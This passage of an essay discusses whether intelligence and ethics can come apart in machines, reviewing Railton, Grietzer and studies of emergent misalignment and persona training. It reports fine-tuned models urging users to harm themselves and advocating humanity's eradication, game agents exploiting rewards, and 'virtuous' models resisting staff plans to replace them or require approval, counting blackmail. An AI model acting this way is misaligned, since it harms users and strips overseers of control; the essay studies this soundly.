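The American philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that planning might suffer after all. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton considers whether the capacities to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant features have a common root, so that neither develops fully without the other. A girl who learns that her brother goes quiet when he is hurt is learning both how to read evidence and what matters to him. If machines learn like this too, it would be hard to remove their responsiveness to ethics "without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence".

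Railton defends a moderate version of the dependence claim, since he doesn't say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. He appeals partly to cognitive deficits in psychopaths, but studies have found only a very small correlation between psychopathy and intelligence.

Dung argues that current training methods suggest the opposite. In reinforcement learning, programmers choose a reward and train a system to get as much of it as possible. The system can become excellent at collecting almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without playing the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for a wide range of complex real-world tasks. A machine that ran a hospital, unlike a program that plays a video game, would have to notice when someone was afraid, and the training that taught it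 to notice might also affect what it cared about.

### Following practices instead of goals

Both sides have assumed that an intelligent machine would have a final goal. Peli Grietzer argues in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) that rational people do not have final goals and that rational machines should not have them either. He thinks people act rationally by taking part in practices, an idea he adapts from MacIntyre. His main example is mathematics as Terence Tao describes it, in which good work builds on earlier good work and tends to lead to more. Grietzer compares a rational action to a note in a melody, which is neither a mere means to the melody nor a separate end.

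Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about kindness tries to make herself and others kinder, and does so kindly. Someone who cares about democracy promotes it democratically. A government that treated democracy as a quantity to maximise might set up a secret police to kill its opponents, and fund the police according to how many opponents they reported. Grietzer points out that the police might then grow powerful enough to distort the government's original purpose.

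He also gives the idea a rough mathematical form. The agent adds two scores for each possible action. If the value is honesty, one score is for how honest the action is, and the other, which has a lower maximum, is for how much honesty to expect from her future actions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the maximums are 10 and 4. A lie that guaranteed a lifetime of honesty would score 0 + 4 = 4, while a frank answer that did little for her future honesty might score 9 + 1 = 10, so she gives the frank answer. She would still prefer a slightly less frank answer that scored 8 + 4 = 12, perhaps because it saves a friendship in which she can be honest for years. An agent who only wanted to maximize honesty over her lifetime would tell the lie.

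So an agent can care about something without pursuing as much of it as possible by any means. But this does not show that maximisers are impossible. Grietzer grants that they "may well be a natural type of agent" and claims only that agents who follow practices are highly natural too. He thinks maximisers are less stable, however, because parts of them may grow powerful by serving the goal and then replace it, as the secret police might. If he is right, machines that care only about paperclips may be rare or short-lived. That would be an important reason to worry less about them, but it is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

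Practices can also be bad. Cruelty may spread through cruel acts, as when older boys at a school beat younger ones, who grow up to do the same. Grietzer mentions forms of "anti-excellence" that can promote themselves. It is also unclear whether a machine devoted to mathematics would be safe. Grietzer asks whether it is still doing mathematics when it searches for new papers, or when it harvests the Earth for computing power. He thinks the practice probably has natural boundaries that rule out taking over the planet, but he also relies on general virtues such as kindness and honesty to restrain every practice. The machine would therefore have to be kind as well as good at mathematics, which is roughly what we would expect if the separability claim is true.

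### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to assume that a more intelligent machine will be a better one. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, 362 people in the United Kingdom read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI going from very low to superhuman intelligence. The instructions defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Participants rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after the change on scales from 1 to 7.

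Ratings of moral competence, which included knowing moral norms and predicting bad outcomes, rose by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation, which included wanting to help people and avoid harm, rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust rose by about 2 points for OmegaAI but hardly changed for Tom. In a later study, people expected greater intelligence to make OmegaAI more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

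Since the definition of intelligence was so thin, participants were probably not counting goodness as part of the word's meaning. They seem to have expected that a machine better at reaching goals would, as a matter of fact, have better goals. This is closer to the dependence claim than to the inclusion claim. But they may have thought only that a very stupid machine cannot want to be fair. In two pilot studies the AI began at about the level of current models, and people still expected it to become more moral, but these studies did not separate motivation from competence.

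The experiments measure what people believe about intelligent machines, not what the machines will be like. Myers and Everett note that today's more capable models do tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to safety training, which a company could leave out.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

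A damaged model might also give terrible answers, so it matters whether its abilities survive. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports tests of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, after training on wrong answers about Brexit or a German cannabis law. On 1,140 general-knowledge questions, the misaligned versions scored within about one point of the original, though they followed instructions somewhat less well. This is good evidence that they kept their knowledge, but answering multiple-choice questions is very different from carrying out a long plan.

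*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both were among the largest, so greater capability evidently gave no protection. The models mastered writing insecure code before they became misaligned, so researchers could often prevent the misalignment by stopping training early.

These results count against a simple version of Railton's hypothesis. Training on a narrow set of bad examples removed much of the models' good conduct but left their knowledge intact. It may also have left their ability to recognise harm. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. They scored the most harmful of ten answers to each test question on a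 scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.07 to 0.71. The models' average rating of their own harmfulness and similar traits rose from close to 0 to 0.62.

The models could therefore describe their conduct as harmful while continuing it, which resembles Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it. Railton could say that the models' responsiveness to ethics partly survived along with their other abilities. But the self-ratings were not always reliable. After Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the models on correct answers, the two smaller ones rated themselves much less harmful but still gave many harmful answers.

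It is also unclear whether the misaligned models acquired bad goals. Some researchers think language models learn to imitate many characters from human writing, and that bad examples strengthen a villainous one. Others suspect that further training makes a model forget its safety training, in which case it has lost a restraint rather than gained a goal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that training on even the most popular online forum answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, which suggests forgetting. But the least popular answers caused more, so the content of the examples matters too. In most of their experiments, misalignment also grew as the models learned the bad examples better. Domingues and colleagues found almost no misalignment in models trained on the same questions with good answers, which is hard to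 explain by forgetting alone.

Domingues and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. "Misaligned" may therefore be no more specific than "vicious", which applies to both cowards and swindlers.

Even so, emergent misalignment supports the first half of the separability claim better than it supports the dependence claim, because a model can come to behave far worse while keeping much the same knowledge.

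### One model with several characters

Narrow training can also make a model behave better more broadly. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that gave unsafe responses to more than 90 per cent of their test requests. They wrote four constitutions, or sets of principles, for a consequentialist, a Kantian, a virtuous agent and a subordinate agent. A larger model revised the small model's answers to fit each constitution, and the researchers trained copies of the small model on the revised answers.

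For some copies, the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. Even the worst of these copies gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original, across many kinds of request. Most copies also reflected the outlook of their constitution. The consequentialist ones, for example, agreed more with utilitarian statements than with Kantian ones. The subordinate character was less distinct.

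Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, compared virtuous and subordinate versions of several models in more detail. In one test, a model worked as an assistant in an imaginary organisation and learned from its inbox that the staff planned, for example, to replace it or require approval for its actions. The virtuous versions acted against such plans more often than the subordinate ones did, but were safer when users asked for help with weapons, misinformation or other wrongdoing. The subordinate versions resembled reason as Herbert Simon described it, a gun for hire, because they accepted control more readily and were easier to use for bad ends.

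The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. The virtuous constitution emphasised autonomy, dignity and the pursuit of excellence, so models trained on it unsurprisingly resisted control. Del Pinal and colleagues also counted both blackmail and asking for reconsideration as acting against a decision, although a conscientious employee might often ask her manager to reconsider and never blackmail anyone. They acknowledge that their measure of existential risk concerns a machine's independence from human control, not whether its ultimate goals are bad.

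These experiments fit the separability claim, since researchers could give the same base model very different characters. But they compared how the characters behaved, not how well they reasoned, so they provide little evidence about the dependence claim. Researchers could test that claim by having a virtuous and a subordinate version each organise a conference for 300 people on a fixed budget. If the subordinate version did just as well, that would be some evidence that its character had not damaged its planning, but it would not refute the inclusion claim. If the guests were meeting to plan a massacre, a believer in inclusion would say that the subordinate version had reasoned badly because it had not considered what the conference was for, however well it had organised the event.
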